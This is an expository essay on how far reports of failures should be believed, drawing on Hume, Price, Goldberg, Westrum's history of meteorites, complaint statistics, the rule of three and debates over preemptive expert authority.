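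Price had denied that an event's improbability affects how far a report of it should be believed, even when the event is drawing a ball. In one of his examples, someone draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says it was black. Price puts the probability that it was black at 90%. If the witness is equally likely to mistake either colour for the other, the correct probability is 1 in 12. Of the two cases, Hume's principle gives the right answer only for the balls, and Price's only for the lottery.

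Millican's repair, which fits both, is that testimony can't make an improbable event more probable than not unless a false report of that very event is less probable than the event itself. The cleaner's complaint only just meets this condition, since 3% of cleaners falsely complain of fumes and 5% of buildings have them.

Earman also limits what follows from the Roman saying. For any fallible witness, some story is too improbable to believe on her word alone. It doesn't follow that there are stories no possible witness could make believable, unless the hearer has given them a probability of zero. An engineer who says that a failure "can't happen", and means it literally, has given it a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so he would have to disbelieve every report of the failure, including true ones.

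### Details that nobody had a reason to invent

The report "my brakes failed" is more like a person's claim to have won the lottery than a newspaper's announcement of the winning number, because a driver who is wrong about her brakes will use much the same words as one who is right. A detail in her report adds weight if she probably wouldn't have given it had her brakes worked.

Suppose the driver mentions that the pedal went firm again after the car had stood for ten minutes, as it does when overheated fluid cools. If half of the drivers with overheated fluid would mention this, but only 1 in 50 of the other drivers who complain of soft pedals would, then her mentioning it multiplies the odds of overheating by 25. If she adds that she was on her way to the dentist, her story becomes more specific but no more credible, because she is as likely to drive to the dentist with good brakes as with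 bad ones.

Price saw that a detail can lose its weight as evidence when people have a motive to invent it. He says people readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but hesitate if told it was number 1. The two are equally improbable, but number 1 makes a better story, so people have more reason to invent it. He also imagines a group of friends who have bet on a certain number. They will believe a stranger who reports that the number came up without knowing of the bet, but someone who knows of it will have trouble convincing them, even if he has no money at stake. Laplace calculated that if the witness to a draw has an interest in ticket 79, and names it in one out of every nine false reports, the probability that it came up falls from 90% to 7.5%.

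The driver's detail about the ten minutes would likewise lose its value as evidence if she had already read about overheated brakes on an owners' forum, or if the manufacturer paid compensation only to drivers whose pedals recovered. In either case, a mistaken report would be nearly as likely as a true one to include it.

In another of Price's examples, a man says he passed the Guildhall during a lottery and heard his own age, the day of the month and the year drawn together. Hardly anyone would believe him. But if he repeats only the numbers, and his listeners notice the coincidence themselves, they have as much reason to believe him as they would with any other numbers. A mechanic can likewise give most weight to the details of a complaint that mean something to him but nothing to the driver.

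### Several people who say the same

Suppose three drivers complain about the same car model, and each complaint is five times as probable if the model has a fault as if it doesn't. If the probability of a fault was 5% beforehand, one complaint raises it to 21%. Three independent complaints raise it to 87%, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 125. If the second and third drivers only repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 21%, no matter how many more people repeat it.

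Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, defines the kind of independence that this requires. Each report must depend directly only on the fact it describes, and not on what other people say. For two reports $E_1$ and $E_2$ of the same failure $F$:

$$P(E_2 \mid F, E_1) = P(E_2 \mid F)$$

$$P(E_2 \mid \text{not } F, E_1) = P(E_2 \mid \text{not } F)$$

If someone already knew whether the model had a fault, hearing the first driver's complaint would not help them predict the second's. The complaints may still occur together, and they will if there is a fault, because it causes both, which is why their agreement is valuable evidence.

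Olsson points out that when one witness slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still has some value. Suppose each of the later drivers would have had a 50% chance of complaining if there were a fault and a 10% chance if there were not. After reading the first driver's post, they pay more attention to their pedals, and the chances rise to 60% and 30%. The first complaint still multiplies the odds of a fault by 5, but each later one only doubles them, so the three together multiply the odds by 20.

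Early writers on probability sometimes overstated how much agreement among witnesses proves. In an anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman reprints, a witness who gives half of full certainty removes half the doubt, a second removes half of what remains, and ten such witnesses give a certainty of 1,023 in 1,024. But if the event was as likely as not to begin with, a witness who leaves its probability at one half has added no evidence, so this method could produce near certainty from ten people tossing coins.

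In 1838 Charles Babbage, the English computing pioneer, argued against Hume that if independent witnesses speak the truth more often than not, enough of them can overcome any improbability. On his figures, each witness who tells ten truths for every falsehood multiplies the odds of the event by ten, so thirteen of them outweigh odds of a trillion to one against it. Earman shows that this works even if the witnesses are wrong more often than right, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't.

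Babbage admitted that all this applies only to independent witnesses, a restriction that matters more as reports accumulate. If there is one chance in a thousand that one false rumour would make all thirteen drivers complain, their combined ratio can't be much above 1,000, although multiplying their individual ratios would give ten trillion.

### When agreement makes the witnesses more credible

So far each reporter has had a fixed likelihood ratio, but a hearer who doesn't know the reporters can learn about them from what they say. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes a model of this that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003. In it, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. Each report changes the hearer's confidence in both the claim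 and the source.

Suppose the fault has a prior probability of 30%, and the hearer thinks each driver is as likely to be reliable as not. If independent drivers report the fault one after another, the model gives these figures:

| Reports of the fault | Probability of the fault | Probability that the first driver is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| One | 56% | 38% |
| Two | 79% | 53% |
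| Three | 92% | 61% |

The first driver loses credibility by saying something improbable, but her report still nearly doubles the probability of the fault, so the hearer should give it weight. The second and third drivers' reports then raise her credibility above where it started. This takes more reports if the fault is rarer. If the fault starts at a 5% probability, three reports raise that to 59% but leave the first driver's credibility at only 39%.

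McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, adds that a witness loses no credibility if an outcome is improbable only because it is specific, as in a fair lottery. If a driver gives her mileage as 48,213, that exact figure is very improbable, but no more so than any other, so it is no reason to trust her less.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Participants lowered their opinion of a source that made an unlikely claim, and raised it again as other sources agreed. They became more sceptical again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as having attended the same poor school. So people can take dependence into account, at least when told about it. Readers of online complaints usually have to find out for themselves which posters have read each other's posts.

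Philosophers disagree about whether agreement can make witnesses credible if they deserve no credit alone. C. I. Lewis thought that agreement can only amplify credibility that each report already has. Laurence BonJour replied that if enough independent witnesses of this kind tell the same story, its truth eventually becomes the only available explanation. Olsson sides with Lewis. If each report is equally probable whether or not the failure happened, each has a likelihood ratio of one, and multiplying these ratios still gives one. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, likewise say that agreement raises confidence when the sources are independent and partially reliable.

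BonJour's idea still has some merit, because real hearers are seldom certain that a witness is worthless. Even a small chance that a stranger is reliable gives his report a likelihood ratio above one. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) gives another reason, arguing that the result about worthless witnesses does not hold when they agree on incidental details. For example, two drivers with poor records might both mention, unprompted, that the horn sounded as the pedal sank. If mistaken drivers picked such details at random from a hundred possibilities, two of them would match only one time in a hundred.

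Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this kind of reasoning "too odd not to be true". A less plausible story from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a plausible one, because people who are wrong rarely give the same strange detail. However, both drivers would probably also give the same strange detail if they had read the same post. Agreement on such a detail makes a common source likely, but the hearer still has to find out whether that source is the failure itself or something the drivers read online.

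### Three hundred complaints

When a product has millions of users, nobody can assess each reporter separately, so companies and regulators count complaints instead. Suppose a phone app has 10 million users, and in an ordinary week 1 in 100,000 of them wrongly complains that it deleted their photos. This background complaint rate produces 100 complaints a week when nothing is wrong. If an update then deletes the photos of 1% of users, or 100,000 people, and 1 in 500 of them complains, the company receives 200 more complaints, or 300 in all.

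Chance can't explain the difference. If users complain independently and average 100 complaints a week, the weekly count will usually vary by about 10 either way. Exactly 300 complaints would be about $10^{56}$ times as probable with the fault as without it. No company should believe that figure, because it depends on the average still being 100 without a fault.

Suppose there was a 1 in 10 chance that something else, such as a news story about apps that delete photos, would triple that week's complaints even with nothing wrong. Readers of such a story would check for missing photos, and some would blame the app for pictures they had deleted themselves. Three hundred complaints are then about a tenth as probable without the fault as with it, so the ratio is only about 10. If the prior was 5%, the probability of the fault rises to 34%, which is lower than the probability reached for the cleaner's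 fumes after her single complaint.

Having more users doesn't solve this problem. An app with 100 million users would receive 3,000 complaints instead of 1,000, but if a news story were just as likely to triple them, the ratio would still be about 10. The company learns more by checking whether there was a news story, whether complaints rose before it appeared, and whether rival apps received more complaints in the same week. Drug regulators compare complaints about one drug with complaints about others for a similar reason. If these checks leave only a 1 in 100 chance that complaints would triple without a fault, the ratio rises to about 100 and the probability of a fault to 84%.

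Checking a sample of complaints may be better still. Even if the fault is real, 100 of the 300 people complaining are wrong about their own photos, so if the company investigates thirty complaints, it should expect to find about ten in which the app deleted nothing. Finding those ten is no reason to dismiss the rest, because if there were no fault, all thirty would be baseless.

Counting complaints also misses faults that affect few people. A fault that deletes the photos of 1,000 users adds two complaints to the usual hundred, and nobody will notice the difference. The company could still discover the fault by reading those two complaints, for instance if both users mention having the same rare model of phone.

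### Who writes in and who doesn't

People who complain are a very unusual sample of users. In the example, 9.9 million users lost nothing, and nearly all of them say nothing because people rarely write to a company when its product works. Of the 100,000 who lost photos, 99,800 also say nothing. They may not have noticed yet, may blame themselves, or may not expect an answer.

Complaints can mislead in either direction because users who had no problem stay silent, and so do most users who lost photos. A visitor to the complaints page sees 300 people who all say the app deleted their photos, and may conclude that it fails everyone. A manager who divides those 300 complaints by 10 million users gets a failure rate of 0.003%. The true rate is 1%, more than 300 times the manager's figure.

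Dividing the number of justified complaints by the share of victims who complain would give the true number of victims, but companies rarely know that share. If 1 in 500 victims complains, 200 justified complaints mean 100,000 victims; if 1 in 50 does, they mean 10,000. The uncertainty also affects comparisons between products. Suppose a car popular with private owners attracts 200 justified complaints, and another, used mostly by rental fleets, attracts 50. If 1 in 500 affected owners complains but only 1 in 5,000 affected renters does, because renters return the car and forget about it, then the rental model has failed 250,000 people and the other 100,000.

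One person's silence is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If a friend uses the app and has never complained about it, the odds that it deleted her photos fall by only about 0.2%, because almost no one who loses photos complains. Asking her would provide much stronger evidence.

How a report reaches the listener also affects how much it should move her belief. If the driver's sister happens to meet an owner whose brakes failed, she has learned something, because most owners of a sound model would have no such story. But if she searches for the model's name and "brakes failed", she will find a complaint whether or not the model has a fault, provided that enough people own one. Finding the complaint then has a likelihood ratio of about one, even if it comes from the same owner she might have met by chance. The same applies when a journalist appeals for victims or a company looks for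 satisfied customers to quote. What the owner says may still help her if he gives details that a mistaken owner would have been unlikely to get right.

A random sample avoids most of these problems. Among 1,000 app users selected at random, about ten will have lost photos, and nine or ten of them would probably never have complained. A survey has to persuade people to answer, and the question may prompt some of them to look for photos they never had. But it reaches users who don't complain, and the company can ask the same question about an app that has no fault to see how many people still say yes.

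## What it proves when an assessment finds nothing

Suppose the cleaner's supervisor does have the air tested, and the technician finds nothing wrong. The complaint had raised the probability of harmful fumes to about 51%. The clean result should lower it by an amount that depends on how likely the technician was to miss the fumes if they were there. The same question comes up whenever people conclude that something hasn't happened because they haven't heard about it, and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg has worked out when that conclusion is safe.

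### "I would have heard about it by now"

Goldberg's essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) takes its title from the thought he defends. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a paper on the epistemology of journalism, explains his account with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She reasons like this:

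1. If Canada had declared war, I would have heard about it by now from a newspaper I rely on.
2. I have heard nothing of the kind from them.
3. So Canada has not declared war.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first premise. Goldberg gives five conditions that together make such a conclusion reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided that Victoria isn't right by luck. Each has a counterpart in a test of the air:

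| Goldberg's condition | Victoria's newspapers | A test for fumes |
|---|---|---|
| A source exists | Some newspaper reports on wars | Someone tested the air, and not only the detergent |
| It covers the matter reliably | Its reporters would discover a war and publish the news | The instrument would register chlorine at harmful levels |
| Enough time has passed | The news has had an hour to reach the website | Sampling continued until after the cleaner emptied her bucket |
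| The source has been silent | She has seen no report of war | The instrument registered nothing |
| The news would have arrived | Her internet connection works | The laboratory would have passed on a bad result |

The supervisor can see from the technician's report that the instrument registered nothing. He has to find out the rest for himself.

For a belief to be justified, Goldberg doesn't require all five conditions to hold, but Victoria must be sensitive to how well her community gathers and spreads news, which he doesn't require for knowledge. If she is, her belief can be justified even if, unknown to her, her newspapers happen to be unable to report on wars during that hour. Likewise, a supervisor who relies on a good laboratory may be justified but mistaken if its instrument broke that morning.

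Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the existence of a source, its reliability and the passage of time into a single coverage condition. They also drop Goldberg's references to investigating and reporting, because eyesight does neither. On their account, a source only has to track whether something is true and make the evidence available, which an air monitor can do as well as a newspaper.

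Pedersen and Kallestrup challenge the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Suppose a source covers a subject so well that, for most claims about it, a person who relies on the source has evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. If she lacks enough evidence to justify believing a claim, that lack is enough to justify denying it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the slogan against critics of the Iraq war when nobody had found the alleged weapons. Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he wasn't entitled to use it.

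Few assessments cover their subject that well, but a clean result can be weak evidence without being enough to justify denial. With $F$ for the failure, and sensitivity for the probability that an assessment detects a failure that is there, its likelihood ratio is:

$$\frac{P(\text{clean} \mid F)}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{not } F)} = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose the technician's instrument never gives a false alarm and always detects harmful fumes when they are in the air, and that buildings with fumes have them on one night in five. If he tests on all five nights, a clean result rules the fumes out. If he picks one night at random, he will miss real fumes four times in five, so a clean result lowers the odds of fumes from 20:19 to 16:19, and the probability from 51% to 46%. If he tests at noon, he will find nothing whether or not the building has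 fumes at night, so the probability stays at 51%. He could report "no harmful fumes detected" in all three cases.

A test can also reveal a failure without anyone outside hearing of it. Axel Gelfert, whom Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss, requires "epistemic penetration", meaning that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up, as when a local reporter's story passes through a global news agency to a national one. Suppose a company's test detects 90% of faults, but the company withholds half of its bad results. Outsiders who see no bad result should multiply the odds of a fault by 0.55, while the company's engineers, after a clean test, should multiply them by 0.1.

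Coverage varies from subject to subject, even within one newspaper. In another example from *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. Jim dismisses this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The police do behave this way in the example, but racial injustice keeps the news from reaching him. Jim could safely have used the same reasoning to dismiss a rumor that a baseball team was moving to another state.

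He may have no way of noticing the difference. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, defends a version of Goldberg's inference for science, in which laypeople may assume that experts would have dealt with any good objection to expert opinion. But Levy accepts that someone who relies on this wrongly may be unable to tell that anything is amiss. He also limits the inference to matters that would make the news. A layperson can't use it to dismiss a video that dates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to 2500 BCE, about nine centuries too early on the accepted dating, because newspapers might not report a change in scholarly opinion about the date. A fault in one model of phone is more like the date of the eruption than like a war with Canada, because it too might go unreported.

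In *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, Hundleby (2021) treats Goldberg's inference as a special case of Douglas Walton's account of when people may close an argument. She places it at the limit of that account because it allows someone to dismiss a surprising claim with hardly any exchange. This is a serious drawback when the claim is a first-hand report. If Jim had asked his colleague why the stops weren't in the newspaper, he might have learned that no reporter had ever come to ask. Hundleby also notes that Walton thinks it a fallacy to treat such a presumption as a deductive proof.

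### Stones from the sky

For much of the eighteenth century, most European scholars denied that stones fall from the sky, partly because they thought they would have heard about it if it happened. In *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (1978), the sociologist Ron Westrum used the episode to study whether and how reports of strange events reach scientists. He argues that scientists reject such events because of their assumptions about how events get reported, as well as their assumptions about nature.

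In 1759 John Pringle, a Fellow of the Royal Society of London and later its president, wrote that he had read every account of fiery meteors he could find and had found "no well-vouched instance" of one reaching the ground. He added that if meteors fell, evidence strong enough to remove all doubt would have appeared long ago. This is the same inference as Victoria's, but Pringle's first premise was false. Westrum points out that the Royal Society's own journal had printed Henry Barham's account of a meteor striking the earth in Jamaica about 1700.

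Another report existed, but Pringle could not have read it. In 1755 five shepherds in Calabria saw a stone fall. The Prince of Tarsia told the story to Domenico Tata, a priest and scholar, who could hardly keep from laughing. Tata asked for the stone and a statement from the witnesses, and both impressed him. But friends warned him that learned people would attack him or politely disbelieve him, and Westrum reports that he published nothing about it for 39 years. Tata had put the stone in a public library, where it eventually went missing.

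Scholars readily believed in fireballs because they could see them for themselves, often over thousands of square miles. Few people saw a stone fall, and those who did were usually peasants or farm workers. In 1769 the French Académie Royale des Sciences received three such stones from independent sources, and its historian remarked on how alike they were. Three members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, analysed one that several workers had seen fall near Lucé. They reported in 1772 that it had not fallen from the sky, and added that "true physicists" had always doubted such stories.

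The chemists' analysis in 1772 found nothing remarkable, but this would probably have been the result even for a real meteorite, because they did not yet have the techniques that later set meteorites apart. They also made no use of the resemblance between the stones, although this required no advanced chemistry. According to Westrum, many people nevertheless took the Académie's verdict as the view of science, and reports travelled even more slowly afterwards.

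In 1790 about three hundred people in the south of France saw a shower of stones. Saint-Amand, a professor at Agen, found their report very funny and asked for a formal deposition. To his surprise he received one signed by the mayor and the town attorney, with a sample. His friend Bertholon, a physicist who edited a journal, wrote that it was pitiful to see a whole municipality certify something "physically impossible".

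Westrum identifies two mistakes in the scholars' reasoning. The fallacy of complete reporting is to assume that people report more of what happens than they do. The fallacy of centrality is to assume that one would know of any report that had been made. The geologist DeLuc committed both. He thought that witnesses saw lightning strike near a stone already on the ground and imagined that the stone had fallen. As evidence, he said that nobody reported falls in the Amazon region, where stones are rare. He didn't know that someone had found a huge iron meteorite near the Brazilian coast in 1784. In a later article, summarised by Corliss (1985) in *Blinded By The Night*, Westrum compared meteorites with two other facts that scientists long rejected, that parents beat thousands of children and that the coelacanth, a fish, had survived.

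Westrum blames ridicule rather than arrogance. Scholars reasonably expected to hear about falling stones, since they probably would have if the stones had been less strange. But they ridiculed people who reported strange events, which discouraged further reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a scholar like Pringle had a 90% chance of finding a well-attested report if stones do fall. Finding none should then divide his odds that they fall by ten. If ridicule cut that chance to 20%, finding none should reduce his odds by only a fifth. And if he counted a report as well attested only when a scholar had seen the stone fall, he was almost certain to find none whether or not stones fall.

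Chemists and collectors changed the scholars' minds by comparing stones. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni, who had never seen a meteorite, published a book that connected fireballs with fallen stones, after three weeks of collecting reports in a Göttingen library. Then Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society, noticed that a stone on show in London, which had reportedly fallen in Yorkshire in 1795, looked like others that correspondents had sent him from Siena. He encouraged the chemist Howard to investigate, and Howard and the mineralogist de Bournon found that such stones contained iron alloyed with nickel, a combination they did not know from any rock formed on Earth. Witnesses in different countries might have copied each other's stories, but that could hardly explain why the stones shared this composition. Saint-Amand read about the work eleven years after he had laughed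 at the deposition. He compared his own sample with the published descriptions, and Westrum quotes his conclusion that one must suspend judgment however absurd an alleged fact may seem.

On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, according to NZ Skeptics' *Who believed stones fall from the sky?* (2007). Dealers in Paris were soon selling them as stones from the moon. The interior minister, Chaptal, asked for an investigation, though Westrum suspects that he may only have wanted to quiet the public. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to L'Aigle, whereas Chladni had weakened his case by never visiting the site of a fall or interviewing witnesses, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Biot had already publicly supported the case for meteorites, so he was hardly neutral, but anyone who doubted him could examine the stones. His report ended nearly all remaining doubt.

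### Stone axes and sea serpents

The scholars who wrongly rejected meteorites also rejected a great deal of nonsense through the same scepticism, which is a good reply to people who cite meteorites in support of UFOs or sea serpents. In many parts of Europe, people believed that pointed stones fell with lightning. One eighteenth-century scholar sorted these "lightning-stones" into fossils, prehistoric tools and a kind of pyrite with a black crust. According to Westrum, modern scientists agree with him about the fossils and tools, and only the black-crusted kind included real meteorites. Anyone who simply believed the witnesses would also have had to believe that prehistoric tools fell from the sky.

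Westrum himself thinks distrust of strange reports usually serves scientists well, given how often such reports have turned out to be fraud or error. He also cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that it may be better to reject anomalous results out of hand than to spend effort refuting each one. People retell the meteorite story because the rejected witnesses were right, so it provides little evidence about how often such witnesses are right.

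This reply defends the scholars' low prior, but not Pringle's inference. He could have kept thinking that falling stones were very improbable while admitting that the lack of good reports added little to the case against them. The Académie also had three similar stones and could easily have compared them. Scientists who doubted sea serpents had no such opportunity because, as Westrum noted, nobody had produced a carcass or a photograph.

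### A thousand clean trials

When an assessment consists of many similar trials, simple arithmetic shows which failure rates a clean result rules out. If a product fails on a proportion $p$ of uses, and the trials are independent and typical of real use, the probability that $n$ trials in a row are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

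$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose the makers of the photo app respond to complaints by opening and saving albums 1,000 times, and lose no photos. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, there would be about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, so the makers can't yet say that the complaints are baseless.

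The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty such series of trials would find no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, which would also depend on the prior. The bound is higher if the engineers can overlook a failure, and doubles to 0.6% if they would notice only half of the missing photos. If one of the 1,000 trials had lost photos, they could no longer claim that the app never deletes anything, but the bound would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

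Now suppose that a user's complaint has left the probability of a fault at 51%, the same as for the cleaner's fumes, and then the 1,000 trials come out clean. How far they should lower that figure depends on how often the fault would show itself:

| Failure rate if the fault is real | Chance that 1,000 trials miss it | Probability of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
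| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 51% |

The trials nearly rule out a fault that occurs once in a hundred uses, but they barely reduce the probability of one that occurs once in ten thousand. It would take about 30,000 clean trials to return the probability of the rarer fault to 5%, where it stood before anyone complained. That many clean trials in a row are one-twentieth as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't, which cancels a complaint with a likelihood ratio of 20.

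Usually nobody knows in advance how often a fault occurs. If the 51% is split equally between a fault at 1 in 100 and a fault at 1 in 10,000, the clean trials lower the total to 32%, almost all of it for the rarer fault. The company should therefore become less confident that the user is right, but more confident that, if she is, the fault is rare.

A company can also count a clean result twice. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new products have a fault, and 80 of those faults are easy to find while 20 are hard. Testing before release catches all the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, or 82% of the total. That leaves 18 faulty products among the 918 that go on sale, about 2%. A complaint with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability that a product is faulty from 2% to 29%. The manufacturer may answer that the product passed a test that catches 82% of faults, and conclude that the probability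 is about 7%. But every product on sale passed that test, so the 2% already reflects it. Running the test again would lower the probability only from 29% to 26%, because the remaining faults are the ones the test is bad at finding.

### Conditions the test never creates

Extra trials help only if the failure could occur in them. Suppose the app deletes photos only when a phone's memory is nearly full, and the engineers test it on new phones with free memory. If 2% of uses take place on nearly full phones, and 5% of those lose photos, the failure rate is 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The engineers could run 10 million trials on their new phones without losing a photo. That result would be equally likely whether or not the app had the fault, so the probability of a fault after the user's complaint would still be 51%.

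The rule of three would give the engineers an upper bound of 3 failures in 10 million, more than 3,000 times lower than the true rate. That bound is correct for phones with free memory, but not for all phones. Similarly, a mechanic might learn more about a car's brakes from one long descent, which heats them, than from a thousand drives round the block with the brakes cool.

If the engineers took their trials at random from real use, about 2% would be on nearly full phones, even if nobody suspected that memory mattered. Some 3,000 such trials would then have a 95% chance of including at least one loss. The engineers can do better by asking the user what was happening when her photos disappeared. If she mentions a storage warning, they can fill a phone's memory and try again. If one trial in twenty on a nearly full phone loses photos, 60 of these trials would have about a 95% chance of reproducing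 the failure. If none of the 60 lost photos, the probability of that particular fault would fall from 51% to about 5%.

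## Whether expert authority replaces one's own experience

The calculations so far have treated an expert's verdict as one more piece of evidence to combine with everything else a person knows. Some philosophers think a layperson should instead let the verdict replace her own reasons. Suppose the mechanic tells the driver that her brakes are sound, and she has good reason to think he knows far more about brakes than she does. On these philosophers' view, she should believe him and stop using her own reasons for doubt, which might include her memory of the pedal going soft.

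Preemption is the view that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the question and doesn't just add to them. Linda Zagzebski gave the view its best-known form in 2012, and *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) quotes her thesis. Someone is an authority for a person if she judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing him than by working it out herself. She doesn't have to forget her own reasons. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* reports Zagzebski's comparison with stopping at a red light because the law requires it. A driver who stops for that reason may also be in a hurry or afraid of a fine, but doesn't base the decision on either.

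### Always backing the better judge

Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, which explains the comparison with law. She also adopted his main argument for the idea, which is about track records.

Suppose a driver and a mechanic separately answer 100 yes-or-no questions about cars. The mechanic gets 90 right, the driver gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will agree on 66 questions and be right on 63 of those. They will disagree on the other 34, and the mechanic will be right on 27 of them. If the driver adopts the mechanic's answer every time, she gets 90 right.

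Raz considers someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's answer extra weight, so that she still sometimes overrules it. If the driver does this and keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets only 80 right. Raz concludes that she can reach the mechanic's level only by letting his judgment preempt hers. Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People tend to predict green in 75% of trials and are right 62.5% of the time, while rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

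Lackey replies that this supports following the mechanic but not setting one's own reasons aside. The driver could weigh both opinions and find that his always outweighs hers. With the invented figures, his answer multiplies the odds by 9 and hers by only 7/3, so she would side with him in all 34 disagreements and get 90 right without preempting her own reasons. She could also adjust her confidence, to 95% when they agree and 79% when they don't, whereas someone who preempts would be 90% confident in both cases.

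Lackey also thinks the driver could do better than always deferring to the mechanic if she overruled him only when she knows he is wrong. Suppose five of the 34 disagreements are about things that happened while she was driving, and she is right about four of them. If she overrules him on those five only, she gets 93 right. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that a layperson can hardly ever know that an expert is wrong. Being sure that the expert is wrong isn't enough, because laypeople are often sure of falsehoods.

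Hexsel is right about certainty, so the outcome depends on how the driver picks the five. Overruling the mechanic helps only in the kinds of disagreement where the driver is right more than half the time, and feeling certain won't reliably identify those. Having been in the car when the problem occurred is a better criterion, and she can apply it without knowing anything about brakes.

### When the expert has already counted it

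Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a narrower kind of preemption that doesn't rely on track records. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues roughly as follows:

1. If a layperson takes an expert's judgment and adds evidence that the expert has already considered, she will end up at least slightly more or less confident than he is.
2. He is better than she is at weighing that evidence, so if she departs from his judgment, she is probably making a mistake.
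3. So it would probably be irrational for her to use that evidence again.

On this account the expert's judgment is an undercutting defeater. It stops one's own experience from counting as further evidence, much as learning that red lights are shining on an object stops its red appearance from counting as evidence that it is red. Suppose a grinding noise triples the odds that a driver's brake pads are worn. The mechanic hears the noise too, inspects the pads, and says that all his evidence, including the noise, multiplies the odds by nine. If the driver then multiplies by three again to get 27, she counts the noise twice.

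Grundmann's own example is Sara, a schoolgirl who learns that Einstein rejected the idea that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Everyday life has given her plenty of evidence for that idea, but Einstein had the same evidence and could judge better than she can how strongly it supports the idea.

The argument works only if the expert has the layperson's evidence. Grundmann accepts this and limits preemption to cases where there is no reason to believe the layperson knows something relevant that the expert doesn't. He also requires that there be no reason to think the expert is relying on considerations from outside their own field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers. He regards exceptions as untypical, which may be true in physics lessons.

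People who report failures usually have evidence that the expert lacks, so the exception normally applies to them. The driver was alone in the car. If she left her keys at the front desk with a note saying "check brakes", the mechanic never learned about the long hill, or that the pedal went firm again after ten minutes. He could weigh all his evidence perfectly and still lack the most useful part. So even if Constantin and Grundmann are right, she may go on using what she knows, and it would be sensible to phone him and tell him.

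Jäger makes the same point with a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. He calculated carefully and chose a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński eventually followed. That was probably wise, since the instructor knew the journey by heart and nothing suggests that Bocheński knew of a hazard the instructor didn't. If Bocheński had just heard that a storm was closing the instructor's route, following in silence would have been foolish.

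Even if the driver tells the mechanic everything, he has only her word for what happened, whereas she remembers it. He may also fail to weigh her evidence properly, for example because of prejudice, as in testimonial injustice. Then the second step of Grundmann's argument fails, even though they share the evidence. But if he listens, asks sensible questions and explains why a worn seal would have left fluid on the wheel, she has very little reason left to doubt his view of the cause.

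Some of a layperson's claims fall outside an expert's authority. Grundmann says that a patient in terrible pain may reject a doctor's judgment, based on a brain scan, that she feels none, because the doctor is an expert in one method of finding out about pain and the patient has a better one. Constantin and Grundmann apply the same reasoning to some outward events. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks at a clear sky and sees no comet, she may trust her eyes, because the astronomer has no better way to tell whether people can see it.

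Jäger objects that if the comet does appear, the layperson has again used a method as good as the astronomer's, so the astronomer would lose his authority by being proved right. But he would lose authority only over whether the comet is visible now, where he no longer needs it, and his success is a good reason to trust his next prediction. Similarly, the driver can believe what she saw when the car rolled through the junction and still defer to the mechanic about hydraulics.

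### Other ways to use an expert

The main rival to preemption is the view that a person should always use her total evidence, in which an expert's word counts heavily. Lackey develops this view by comparing experts to advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and weigh what they said. If expert testimony replaced the jurors' other reasons, there would be little point in having jurors.

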